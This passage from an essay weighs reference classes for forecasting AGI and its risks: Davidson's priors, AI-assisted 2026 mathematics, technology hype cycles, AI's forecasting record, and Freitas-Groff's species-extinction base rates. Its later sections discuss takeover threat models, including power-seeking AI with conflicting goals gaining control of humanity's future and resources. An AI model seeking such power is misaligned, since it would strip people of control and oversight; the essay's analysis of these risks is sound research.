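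The choice of unit is a separate difficulty. Switching from years to months changes nothing if the forecaster adjusts *p* to keep, say, the chance of success in the first 20 years the same, but switching to computation nearly quadruples the central estimate. Past research goals do little to show which unit is right. The starting date matters less. Davidson tried starting in 2000, about when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a human brain has, and in 5000 BC, giving ancient years less weight because technology advanced so slowly then. With *p* at 1/300, the chance by 2036 was 4.8% starting from 2000 and about 3% starting from 5000 BC.

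The most serious objection is that the method ignores everything researchers have learned from AI itself. Davidson left this evidence out on purpose, because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term numbers too high, since AI was clearly far from AGI. By late 2026 it probably makes them too low, because his isolated forecaster would not know that AI can finish software tasks that take a person a working week, or that it could do almost none of them five years earlier.

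Davidson also wrote that his method is of little use when people can measure how far they have come towards a goal and how fast they are moving, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. METR's time horizon is an imperfect measure of progress towards AGI, for the reasons given in the last section. But it is still far more informative than knowing only that 70 years have passed, so forecasts from this class should now get much less weight than in 2021.

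### What 2026 did to the class of conjectures

Mathematicians publish lists of open problems in advance, which makes it harder to overlook the failures. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven problems and offered a million dollars for solving each. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) recounts that by the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved only the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2003. That is one success in about 160 problem-years (three for Poincaré and 26 for each of the other six), very close to the 1 in 170 that AI Impacts found. The match is reassuring, though one success can't confirm a rate.

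In 2026, mathematicians working with AI announced solutions to two more of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. One was the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved in November while working with Claude. At the pre-2026 rate, the chance of solving any of the remaining six in a given year was about 3.5%.

The wider count is even further from the old rate. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than the total for 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. At the old rate of 1 in 170 a year, the expected number for six months is 0.3. If the new pace continued, half of the remaining problems would be resolved in about 11 months.

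Counts like this need a known denominator. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, and those papers alone would show only successes. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. Of the 372 results, 63% were full solutions and 27% covered special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. The record of what was open can also be wrong. On a website that tracks problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, 111 changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

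In August 2026, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* concluded that mathematics had probably sped up but that the speed-up was hard to measure, and used lists written in advance as a crude test. Results since then have confirmed the speed-up, but its measured size still depends on which list is used.

The new results contradict the assumption that a year of trying always has the same chance of success. The figure of 1 in 170 came from a period when people did all the mathematics. The average result in OpenAI's release took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at between $100 and $1,000. At that price, a calendar year can hold far more attempts. It would still be a mistake to put the new rate into Davidson's formula as a higher *p*, because *p* describes the first year of AI research, 1956, and nothing that happened in 2026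 bears on how hard AGI looked then.

The same could happen to AI research, and Davidson's second definition of a trial gives a rough idea of the effect. If AI systems count as researchers and the total amount of AI research ever done doubles every year from 2027, each year contains as many trials as about 16 years in an ordinary field. With *p* still at 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 5% to about 26%. The yearly doubling is invented, but the example shows that a forecaster can accept Davidson's pessimistic starting point and still expect AGI fairly soon.

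Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case because a computer can check a proof, so a model can make thousands of attempts and keep the ones that work. Nobody has an equally reliable test for good judgement or the ability to run a company. Practical results may also take longer. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he had no doubt that some of the ideas would lead to one once people understood them. Davidson's doubt that proving theorems resembles building AGI therefore still applies, but it now limits the optimism this class can support rather than the pessimism.

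## Technologies that were heavily promoted and fell short

Promoters have announced many technological revolutions that never came, and sceptics expect AI to disappoint in the same way. The Economist concluded in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) that "easy come, easy go" was the best guide to AI's future from the history of technology. Acemoglu, whose productivity forecast was among the lowest, has warned against believing the "AI hype", as Fisher and Severini (2025) note in *Making AI Inevitable*. Some superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts) have also suspected hype.

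This suspicion has a sound statistical basis. People promote the technologies they have the highest hopes for, and the highest hopes are more likely than others to be overestimates, so even honest promoters tend to promise too much. But this doesn't tell us how much to discount their claims, which we can estimate only by deciding which technologies belong in the class and counting how many fell short.

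### What belongs in the class

Molecular nanotechnology is one of the clearest examples. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described machines that would build objects atom by atom, but nobody has built one. The metaverse is a more recent case. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 and spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual worlds that few people visit. Supporters of blockchain, the shared ledger behind Bitcoin, expected it to replace banks and contracts, but people still use it mostly to trade cryptocurrencies.

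In other cases, the verdict depends on which promise we judge and when we judge it. 3D printers never became a normal household appliance, but factories use them routinely. Electricity would have looked like a disappointment in 1900. Ford promised in 2016 to have driverless taxis by 2021, then closed its self-driving venture in 2022. At that point driverless cars looked like an obvious example of a technology that fell short, but Waymo now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities.

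A list of failures compiled from memory can't show how often heavily promoted technologies fail. The Ash Center's *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate* argues that the effort to make AI seem inevitable follows an old pattern, and its examples include railways, cars, electricity and computers. Those technologies did change the world, so heavy promotion alone doesn't reliably distinguish failures from successes.

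### Counting with Gartner's hype cycle

The main attempts to count technologies that fell short use lists from Gartner, a research firm that has placed new technologies on its "hype cycle" since the 1990s. The cycle is a curve with five stages: a breakthrough attracts attention, expectations peak, they collapse into a "trough of disillusionment", firms gradually learn what the technology is good for, and it settles into productive use. Gartner's Jackie Fenn adapted the curve in 1995 from a graph in a 1992 magazine article. According to the blockchain critic David Gerard, the article's author had not measured anything and never assumed that every technology would recover.

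In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), technology investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's hype cycle lists and concluded that the median technology doesn't follow the curve. He argued that people think it does because they remember the technologies that succeeded and unconsciously recall their own predictions as better than they were. His firm, Icon Ventures, said Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well".

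The Economist extended Mullany's work by tracing technologies through Gartner's data and adding its own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide use. Of those that fall into the trough that follows the excitement, six in ten do not recover.

The share of technologies that succeed could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, because neither number measures it directly. If the technologies that fall into the trough and recover are 20% of the total and 40% of those that fall, then 50% of all technologies fall and 30% stay there. The other 50% never have a slump. Some of these, such as cloud computing and social media, went more or less straight to wide use, and others may have faded without anyone noticing.

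Academic studies of the same lists haven't settled the matter. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the cycle in Gartner's databases and found inconsistencies. Kaivo-oja, Lauraeus and Knudsen (2020), in *Picking the ICT technology winners*, analysed 151 technologies on the lists from 2008 to 2017. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites that study as showing that most technologies pass through all five stages, which is hard to reconcile with The Economist's figure of one fifth. Both counts rely on Gartner analysts' opinions of where each technology stands on the curve, so they may not reflect its actual progress.

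A technology that drops off Gartner's hype cycle has not necessarily failed. Gartner (2019) removed most of the previous year's entries to make room for new ones, and pointed out that the old ones might still be important. The smartphone first appeared in 2006, when it was shown as recovering from a slump, although it had apparently never had one. AI is especially hard to count because it appears under several names. Fortune (2016) reported that Gartner had placed machine learning at peak hype that year. Eight years later, Fortune (2024) reported that generative AI, a kind of machine learning, was past its peak and heading for the trough. It is unclear whether these count as one technology or two, and whether machine learning ever failed.

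### AI's own record

Early AI researchers were too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosive development in science in 1978, and by 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994.

Governments lost patience with AI. The US stopped funding machine translation after a critical report in 1966. In the early 1970s its defence research agency cut spending on AI, and Britain ended support for it at all but two universities. Historians call this period of reduced funding the first AI winter, though some date it differently. Funding returned in the 1980s for "expert systems", programs that imitated specialists' decisions in a narrow field. By 1986, one was saving the computer maker Digital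 Equipment Corporation about $40 million a year. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, but a second winter followed.

The history of AI includes one clear episode of overoptimism about human-level AI, from about 1956 to 1973. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed this history for Open Philanthropy by reading histories of the field and tracking down the original predictions. He found that the 1980s boom was mainly about useful, narrow programs. A search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power. This evidence weakens the common argument that today's forecasts are probably too optimistic because AI has been hyped repeatedly.

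Later accounts have exaggerated even that episode. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. A 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists gives a better idea of opinion at the time. It found that 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years and 32% in 20 to 50 years. Those forecasts were too early, but the largest group, 42%, expected it to take more than 50 years.

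Muehlhauser also thought that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was largely right in 1965 about the weaknesses of the methods of the time. Dreyfus reached his conclusion by examining how the programs worked, without using a reference class of failed technologies.

The best-known attempt to measure this optimism is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), which used 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala attributed 62 of the predictions to experts. Of those, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts' and that experts might be repeating old mistakes.

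The comparison between expert and non-expert predictions rested on a spreadsheet error. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) showed that the column used to identify experts actually recorded how each person had reached the prediction. Kurzweil and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by who had made them.

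| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, and people who had chosen to work on AGI were the most optimistic. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimated that this self-selection makes the median prediction about two decades too early, and that the tendency for predictions of early AI to get published adds less than a decade. Both estimates are guesses from thin data. In an edited version of the collection of forecasts, about 70% came from the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

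Until someone builds AGI, a prediction of its date can fail only by being too early. If AGI arrives in 2035, a prediction of 2100 will have been 65 years too late, but no list of failed predictions can include it yet. A record of fifteen failures out of fifteen therefore adds almost nothing to the fact that AGI has not arrived, which Davidson's method already counts.

Forecasts about narrower AI abilities have missed in both directions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares forecast dates with the dates when AI reached various milestones. AI could write simple algorithms in Python in 2021, five years ahead of the forecast, and could answer open-ended factual questions well in 2022, four years ahead. But it had missed the forecast dates for folding laundry and for playing the video game Angry Birds as well as the best humans. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023)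 describes a July 2021 analysis that found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Language models then surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023 by improving so quickly, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra's forecasts for 2026 also underestimated the pace of progress. A correction for optimism based on the 1960s would have made these recent forecasts worse.

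Sceptical predictions based on history can also be wrong. Fisher and Severini describe how Theodore Modis, who thinks growth usually levels off in an S-shaped curve, fitted one to internet use in the early 2000s. He expected use to settle at around 72%, but in the US it has reached about 92%. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, recalls thinking that people he knew were making a bad bet by devoting their careers to AI. The bet turned out far better than he had imagined. However, his examples are people who became prominent, so they are as selective as a sceptic's list of failed technologies.

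### When investors lose and the technology wins

A technology can ruin its investors and still change the economy. British railway shares crashed after the mania of the 1840s, but the companies used the money they had raised to build lines across the country. After the market crashed in 2000, 135 large internet companies failed, but the fibre-optic cables that telecoms firms had paid for during the boom became part of today's network. In both cases, a forecast based on share prices after the crash would have badly underestimated the technology.

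AI could go the same way. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). That is a little over 2% of US GDP, whereas railway building took up roughly 7% of Britain's national income at its peak in 1847. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's sales had almost tripled in a year, but that it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter. The planned investment is about 18 times OpenAI's yearly revenue at that rate. This ratio overstates the gap because the four companies are also building for other customers and for their own products, but investors could still lose a great deal even if AI keeps improving.

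A crash in AI investment might leave less useful infrastructure behind than earlier crashes did. Railway lines and cables lasted for decades, and later firms could use them cheaply. Much of the money for AI goes on chips, which newer ones outperform within a few years. A crash could also delay transformative AI by slowing the growth of training runs. The AI winters are a better guide to that risk than the railways, because research funding fell sharply during them.

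### Updating the base rate

AI already has a record of its own, which a forecaster should combine with the base rate. Suppose that 20% of heavily promoted technologies become lasting successes, the bottom of the range that The Economist's figures allow. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose also that 40% of lasting successes gain a billion users within their first few years, compared with 1% of failures. The evidence is then 40 times likelier if AI is a lasting success. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, and Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 40:

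**odds of lasting success = 1/4 × 40 = 10 to 1, a probability of 10/11, or 91%**

The likelihood ratio of 40 is invented, and the result depends on it. If the evidence is only ten times as likely for a technology that succeeds as for one that falls short, the probability that AI lasts is 71%. If the ratio is still 40 but the base rate is 5%, the probability is 68%, so a forecaster can start out quite sceptical and still end up expecting AI to last.

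Talk of an AI slump has also been mostly about mood and profits. The Economist's evidence in 2024 included a Census Bureau estimate that only 5.1% of American firms used AI to produce goods and services. The bureau's March 2026 figure was more than three times as high, though on a broader measure. The Economist's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment* reported that many bosses were losing faith in generative AI, but also that ChatGPT's weekly users had doubled to 800 million since February 2025. Gartner finds that concerns about generative AI have shifted from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and pay for themselves. Those doubts are much more about how large AI's economic effect will be than about whether the technology will survive.

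A technology can be a lasting success and still fall far short of transforming the world. Smartphones and social media have billions of users, but neither changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Technologies like these are about as likely to reach a billion users as transformative ones are, so reaching that number hardly changes the odds that a technology is transformative. If one lasting success in a hundred is transformative, the 91% chance of lasting success implies about a 0.9% chance of transformation. To raise that estimate much, a forecaster needs evidence that AI can replace human labour and research across most of the economy.

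## The arrival of a more capable species

As humans spread, other animals lost control of their world to a more capable species. Humans have never lost control this way, but many people who worry about superhuman AI look at what happened to other species and ask whether AI could do the same to us.

### Gorillas and the second species

The best-known version of the argument is Bostrom's, which Freitas-Groff quotes from a preview of the book *Superintelligence*. Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains, so the fate of gorillas now depends more on us than on the gorillas themselves. If machines surpassed us in general intelligence, our fate would depend on them in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "gorilla problem".

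Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, calls it the "second species" argument. Intelligence lets humans run complex societies and use advanced technology, which is how they control the world. AIs will eventually be better at both, and if they don't want to obey us, humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo thought this version relied on vague intuitions and broke it into four claims, which together have a significant chance of coming true unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it:

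1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with ours.
4. They will gain control of humanity's future.

The history of other species is mainly evidence for the last claim. It shows that a much more capable agent with its own goals can end up in control even if nobody else wants it to. It provides little evidence about the second and third claims, because humans got their goals from evolution and AI will get its goals some other way.

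### Choosing the denominator

Freitas-Groff made the only full attempt to quantify this argument, in a paper that won a second prize in Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest. He asked what share of other species dies out when a much more intelligent species appears, and what share of their resources the new species takes. His answers assume that superhuman AGI exists, so they have to be multiplied by the chance that it arrives.

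He starts with the megafauna, large animals such as mammoths and giant ground sloths. About half of these species died out soon after humans reached them. If AI is to humans as humans were to these animals, the chance of human extinction is 50%.

But humans are only one intelligent species. As far as Freitas-Groff knows, no other living great ape has ever driven another species to extinction, so he counts each of the others as a zero. Averaging over eight great ape species turns 50% into 6.25%, and averaging over 450 primate species turns it into 0.11%. He repeats the calculation for other records, and for genera (groups of related species) he divides by four great ape genera or 72 primate genera.

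| What died out or may die out | Humans alone | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammal species, projected over 100 years | 15.9% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

The last row is a projection from the conservation status of living mammals, so most of those extinctions have not happened and some may never happen.

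The choice of victims changes the estimate about fourfold, from 15.9% to 67%. The choice of denominator can change it 450-fold. It is easier to judge the denominator if we write the calculation as a product:

**chance of extinction = chance that AI affects humans as humans affected other animals × share of those animals that died out**

Dividing by eight sets the first factor at 1/8, and dividing by 450 sets it at 1/450. Setting it at one half gives 25% from the same megafauna data. The number of living apes is a strange basis for this factor, because superhuman AI is by definition more capable than humans and should be less likely to resemble an orangutan than a person. The case for dividing by eight is that greater intelligence has usually not been enough for a species to wipe out its neighbours. Dividing by 450 is much harder to defend, since it treats every species of lemur and monkey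 as a comparable case.

Freitas-Groff recognises part of this problem. He says that humans may be a special case but are probably also the most intelligent one, so AI could be more dangerous to us than we are to other animals. He also counts only living species. If we add about 17 extinct human species and assume that none caused extinctions, the average for the megafauna falls from 6.25% to 2%.

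### Invasive mammals on islands

Freitas-Groff also includes invasive species, which may be no more intelligent than the animals they meet but bring abilities new to the place. Each predatory mammal that people introduce to an island, such as a cat or a rat, raises a bird species' chance of extinction by roughly 0.58 percentage points. Introduced plant-eaters have no such effect. He estimates that a single invader will eventually wipe out about 0.3% of all the species that invasive mammals threaten.

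This class has many more members than the human one, and they are separate cases. It gives much lower numbers, partly because each figure is for a single invader, and many islands received several. The difference between predators and plant-eaters shows that what the newcomer eats matters a great deal, which suggests that for AI, goals may matter as much as ability.

### Converting human history into AI time

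Humans took tens of thousands of years to spread across the world and wipe out the megafauna. To estimate the risk in the first 50 years of superhuman AI, Freitas-Groff needed to decide how much of that history AI could fit into 50 years. He averaged over two answers.

The first assumes that AI acts at the speed of a biological species. Humans had almost no effect on other species in their first 50 years, so every estimate based on humans becomes zero. Invasive mammals have lived in their new habitats for about 200 years, and he assumes that they caused extinctions at a steady rate.

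The second measures time by computation. Freitas-Groff combined Cotra's estimate of how much computation a human brain performs with population figures to get the total for all humans up to the megafauna extinctions. He then used her forecasts to estimate the chance that AI would perform that much additional computation within a given time. He puts the chance at 24.7% for ten years and 100% for 50 years.

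If a brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 3 × 10^22 a year. If an average of two million people were alive over 40,000 years, their brains together performed about 2.5 × 10^33 operations. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, which one brain would perform in about ten years. If the largest training run kept growing 3.6-fold to fivefold a year, a single run would match the 40,000-year total between 2034 and 2038, though chips and electricity will probably run short first.

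The conversion is the weakest step in the method. Mammoths died out because people hunted them and changed their habitat, which takes physical time however fast anyone thinks. An AI could perform 40,000 years' worth of computation in a decade and still have to wait for someone to build a factory. The conversion could also overestimate the time needed, because nearly all the thinking people did in those 40,000 years had nothing to do with mammoths. Freitas-Groff gives weight to the slower answer because AI might need real time to persuade or kill large numbers of people.

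### The 50-year result

Freitas-Groff's summary table puts the chance of extinction within 50 years at 6.69% using the arithmetic mean and 0.524% using the geometric mean, but the section that derives these figures gives 8.24% and 0.907%. The arithmetic means for the total risk, with no time limit, also differ (8.9% in the table and 11.0% in the text). He probably revised his data or weights and updated only one set of numbers.

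The choice of mean matters far more than this discrepancy. With equal weights, the three megafauna estimates of 50%, 6.25% and 0.11% have an arithmetic mean of 18.8%, mostly because of the first. For the geometric mean, Freitas-Groff converts each chance to odds, which here are 1 to 1, 1 to 15 and about 1 to 900. He multiplies the odds and takes the cube root, which gives about 1 to 24, or 4%. A very small estimate can greatly lower the geometric mean but hardly affects the arithmetic mean.

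If the weights represent how likely each version of the class is to be the right one, the arithmetic mean is correct. A one in three chance that the true risk is 50% implies an overall risk of at least 17%, whatever the other two estimates are. The geometric mean is easier to justify when the estimates are several people's noisy guesses at the same number. Freitas-Groff's entries are mostly different views about which cases count, so the arithmetic mean seems the better summary of his data, if one accepts his weights. Multiplying by a 50% chance that superhuman AI arrives reduces 6.69% to about 3.3%.

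### The share of resources

Freitas-Groff used the same method to estimate how much of the world a newly capable species takes over. Humans use about half of all land, or 15% of the Earth's surface including the oceans. Humans and their livestock make up 4% of animals by weight, but only 0.016% of all living matter, most of which is plants. He also included the 69% average fall in wildlife populations since 1970, although a population can fall without another species taking its resources.

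He divided these figures among apes and primates as before and gave equal weight to the slow and fast versions of AI time. The resulting share of resources that AI controls within 50 years is 5.99% using the arithmetic mean and 0.0141% using the geometric mean.

The second number is hard to take seriously. It means that AI would control about one part in 7,000 of what humans have, and it is so low partly because one of the entries is below one in ten billion. The choice of denominator again decides the result, even before any division among apes. Wild mammals make up only a few per cent of all mammals by weight, so humans and their livestock make up well over 90%. Total mammal weight is probably a better denominator than all living matter, because other large mammals need much the same land and food as we do.

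In replies to readers, Freitas-Groff explained that AI could control a large share of resources without people losing their autonomy, if people still decided how the AI used those resources. His rough guess was that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10% of the future.

### Governments and corporations

Governments and corporations are agents that combine the work of many minds, and they are already more capable than any one person. Freitas-Groff treats them as another reference class for the question of resources.

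| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| People who are citizens of a state | 99.9% |
| Corporations' share of the world's assets | 54% or 63%, depending on the measure |
| US government spending as a share of GDP | 44% |
| Workers whom governments employ, in rich countries | 18% |
| Governments' share of the world's assets | 9% |

The arithmetic mean of his estimates is 40%. The geometric mean, which is calculated from odds, is higher at 59% because a share of 99.9% means odds of about 1,000 to 1. He halved both means to get 50-year figures of 20% and 29%, which are far above the figures for species.

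He didn't use this class for extinction. He considered counting the loss of minority languages, 90% of which may disappear according to one projection, and the fall in self-employment since the industrial revolution. But most of the people involved joined a larger group rather than dying out.

Governments and corporations show that capable agents can gain control of a great deal without killing less capable ones, but these institutions need people as workers, customers, soldiers and voters. Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that human abilities still limit corporations and human values still guide them, and that neither would be true of a corporation made up only of AIs. This class is therefore a reasonable guide to AI that works inside human institutions, but a poor one to AI that could do without them.

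### Climate or hunting

The 50% for megafauna assumes that humans caused the extinctions, but researchers have long debated the relative roles of hunting and climate change. The order of events favours hunting, because in each place the losses followed people's arrival. Australia lost most of its large animals more than 40,000 years ago, the Americas lost theirs about 13,000 years ago, and New Zealand's giant moa disappeared within a couple of centuries of the first human settlement there, about 700 years ago. Many of the animals had also survived earlier swings between cold and warm periods. The cause is hardest to establish in the Americas, because people spread there as the last ice age was ending, and archaeologists have found remains of hunts for only a few of the lost species.

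Freitas-Groff accepts that humans were the main cause of the megafauna extinctions. He notes that 62% to 80% of megafauna died out in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside humans or their ancestors for much longer. He sees a parallel with AI that improves suddenly. If the parallel holds, gradual progress would be safer because people would have time to adapt. However, animals in Africa had hundreds of thousands of years to adapt, and people may have only a few years.

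The climate debate matters less to the forecast than the choice between humans and great apes, which makes four times as much difference. If humans caused only half of the losses, the 50% figure would fall to 25% and the great ape average would fall to 3.1%.

### Whether intelligence explains control

A more basic objection is that greater intelligence hasn't generally led to control. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees have never controlled the fate of mice, despite being far more intelligent. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* makes the same point with elephants and moths. Organisms with little or no brain may even have caused some of the largest biological disasters. Freitas-Groff mentions microbes called cyanobacteria, which may have set off a global ice age, and burrowing worms, which may have wiped out much of the earliest animal life.

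*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the record shows a single divide, between humans and all other animals. Animals on the cleverer side win against those on the other, but differences between animals on the same side matter little. There might be a similar divide between humans and future AI, but according to the post there is no reason to be 90% confident of it. This seems the best reading of the evidence, and it also explains why the denominator is so hard to choose. We can't use the great apes to estimate how likely a second divide is, because seven of the eight species never crossed the first.

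People also disagree about why humans became so much more powerful than other species. Carlsmith notes that one person without education or help would do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that human power comes from technology, since people today have almost the same brains as their distant ancestors but can change the planet's climate. They reject the idea of ranking species on a scale of intelligence with AI above us, and they doubt that AI will be more capable in any useful sense than people who use AI.

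Brains alone don't explain human dominance, but this doesn't make AI safe. AI systems can also use technology, work in groups and build on what others have learned, and they can copy themselves and share information much faster than people can. The disagreement is over whether AI will remain a tool that adds to people's power or become agents with power of their own. The animal record can't settle this, because no animal started as a human tool and later became more capable than its owner.

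Brock (2026) complains in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* that podcast speakers use the comparison to skip this question. The comparison conveys helplessness but doesn't show which abilities would put people in the gorilla's position. Brock wants anyone who uses the argument to identify what the machine can do and explain how that would give it power over people who oppose it. This is a fair demand, and Ngo's four claims are one attempt to meet it.

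The physicist Max Tegmark still uses the comparison. In an October 2026 interview reported in InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026), he defined a species as something that can preserve its complexity and copy itself, and said that AI qualifies. He imagines robots that clear land, build factories and produce more robots. A computer virus comes close to meeting this definition too, so calling AI a species adds little. The important part of his argument is the factories, which today's AI can't build without people.

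### Neanderthals

Neanderthals may be a closer match for us than mammoths are. They made tools, used fire and lived in groups, and they needed much the same food and shelter as the modern humans who arrived in Europe about 45,000 years ago. *We Are the Neanderthals* (Pinheiro, 2026) compares the position of today's humans to that of the Neanderthals. A reader of Freitas-Groff's paper similarly argued that AI might compete with people for resources more than people compete with elephants.

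Freitas-Groff looked into this but left it out because the base rate was too unclear. Of about 18 human species, he thought modern humans might have driven one, the Neanderthals, to extinction. That is about 6%, close to his arithmetic mean for other species. He found weaker claims about *Homo floresiensis*, a very small species from Indonesia. The best study he found attributed most of the extinctions to climate change and said modern humans may have contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction.

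The denominator is a problem here too. Many of the 18 species died out long before modern humans could have met them, so they can't be evidence of what happens when a more capable species arrives. If only five were still alive when modern humans spread out of Africa, one extinction attributed to modern humans gives a rate of 20%. All of them are now gone, whatever the cause, so blaming modern humans for every case would give 100%.

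Neanderthals also interbred with modern humans, and most people alive today carry some Neanderthal DNA. Freitas-Groff doesn't count a species that merged into a larger population as extinct in the relevant sense. Humans and AI can't interbreed, although Sam Altman, who now heads OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that some kind of merger between people and machines was probably the best case.

### Species that live side by side

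Under the ecological principle of competitive exclusion, two species that depend on the same limited resources can't coexist indefinitely. If it applied to humans and AI, one would eventually displace the other. But Freitas-Groff finds little empirical support for the principle and regards the low extinction rates in his own data as some evidence against it.

Weaker species often survive because they are useful. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes wolves that leave young baboons alone, apparently because the baboons help them find rodents. People could wipe out bees but protect them because bees pollinate crops. Similarly, AI might let people survive if it needed them.

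Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer a version of this argument in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that some horses survived the arrival of engines because people still found them useful or loved them. But they argue that a superintelligent AI could find a better use for the matter and energy that people take up, so humans would survive only if it cared about them in particular. This is a good reply to the example of the bees, which survive partly because nobody has a cheaper way to pollinate crops. However, the reply depends on AI having nearly unlimited technology, and the years before then could be much more like the case of the bees.

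Elon Musk expects AI's indifference to protect people. In an interview broadcast in October 2026 and described in 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), he said that humans could no more command a vastly more intelligent AI than chimpanzees could command humans, but that AI might have as little interest in controlling us as people usually have in interfering with chimpanzees in the forest. Chimpanzees are a poor example of indifference protecting a species, because they are endangered, largely by people hunting them and clearing the forests where they live. Tegmark's comparison with ants, which people destroy when they get in the way, is closer to how people have treated chimpanzees.

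### Humans build AI

The most important difference between AI and any past newcomer is that people are building it. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, as Carlsmith notes, whereas people can control much of how they train AI and what powers they give it. Partly for this reason, he called the second-species argument "very far from airtight" in a 2024 essay, though he also called it the most succinct case for worrying about AI.

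How much this helps depends on how well developers can choose what they get. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that modern AI is grown more than it is designed, according to 观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026). Engineers set up a network and a training process, but they can't directly see why the finished model behaves as it does. Pachocki also said that no laboratory had solved how to monitor and align such systems. Developers therefore have much more influence over AI than chimpanzees had over humans, but less than engineers have over a bridge they design.

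Freitas-Groff thought his estimates might be too high because humans design AI. But he leaned slightly towards thinking they were too low, because AI might exceed humans by more than humans exceed other animals, and might improve itself. The data provide no basis for either adjustment. People have bred dogs and cattle to suit human needs, but no species has ever deliberately shaped one more capable than itself.

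Carlsmith uses other species only as background, and bases his forecast on whether people will build AI systems that plan and pursue goals, how hard it will be to keep them from seeking power, and whether anyone could correct a failure in time. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such AI by 2070 at about 5%, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

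## Failed predictions of doom and inventions that were feared

Many people have predicted disasters that never came, and sceptics often treat warnings about AI as another example. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis calls the panic about AI the latest in a series that all proved wrong. His list includes famine, overpopulation, peak oil and the zombie apocalypse.

Lists like this combine three classes: prophecies that the world will end, experts' warnings of large disasters, and inventions that seemed able to wipe out humanity. Separating them helps because a failed prophecy is mostly evidence about how reliable prophets are, so it is weaker evidence about the danger of inventions than a feared invention that turned out to be safe.

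### Prophecies of the end of the world

The eBible Fellowship, a small online religious group, expected the world to end on 7 October 2015, partly because of a recent lunar eclipse. Two days later, ThinkAdvisor's *The World Is Ending, Invest as if It Won't* (2015) put the success rate of all such predictions at 0.0%.

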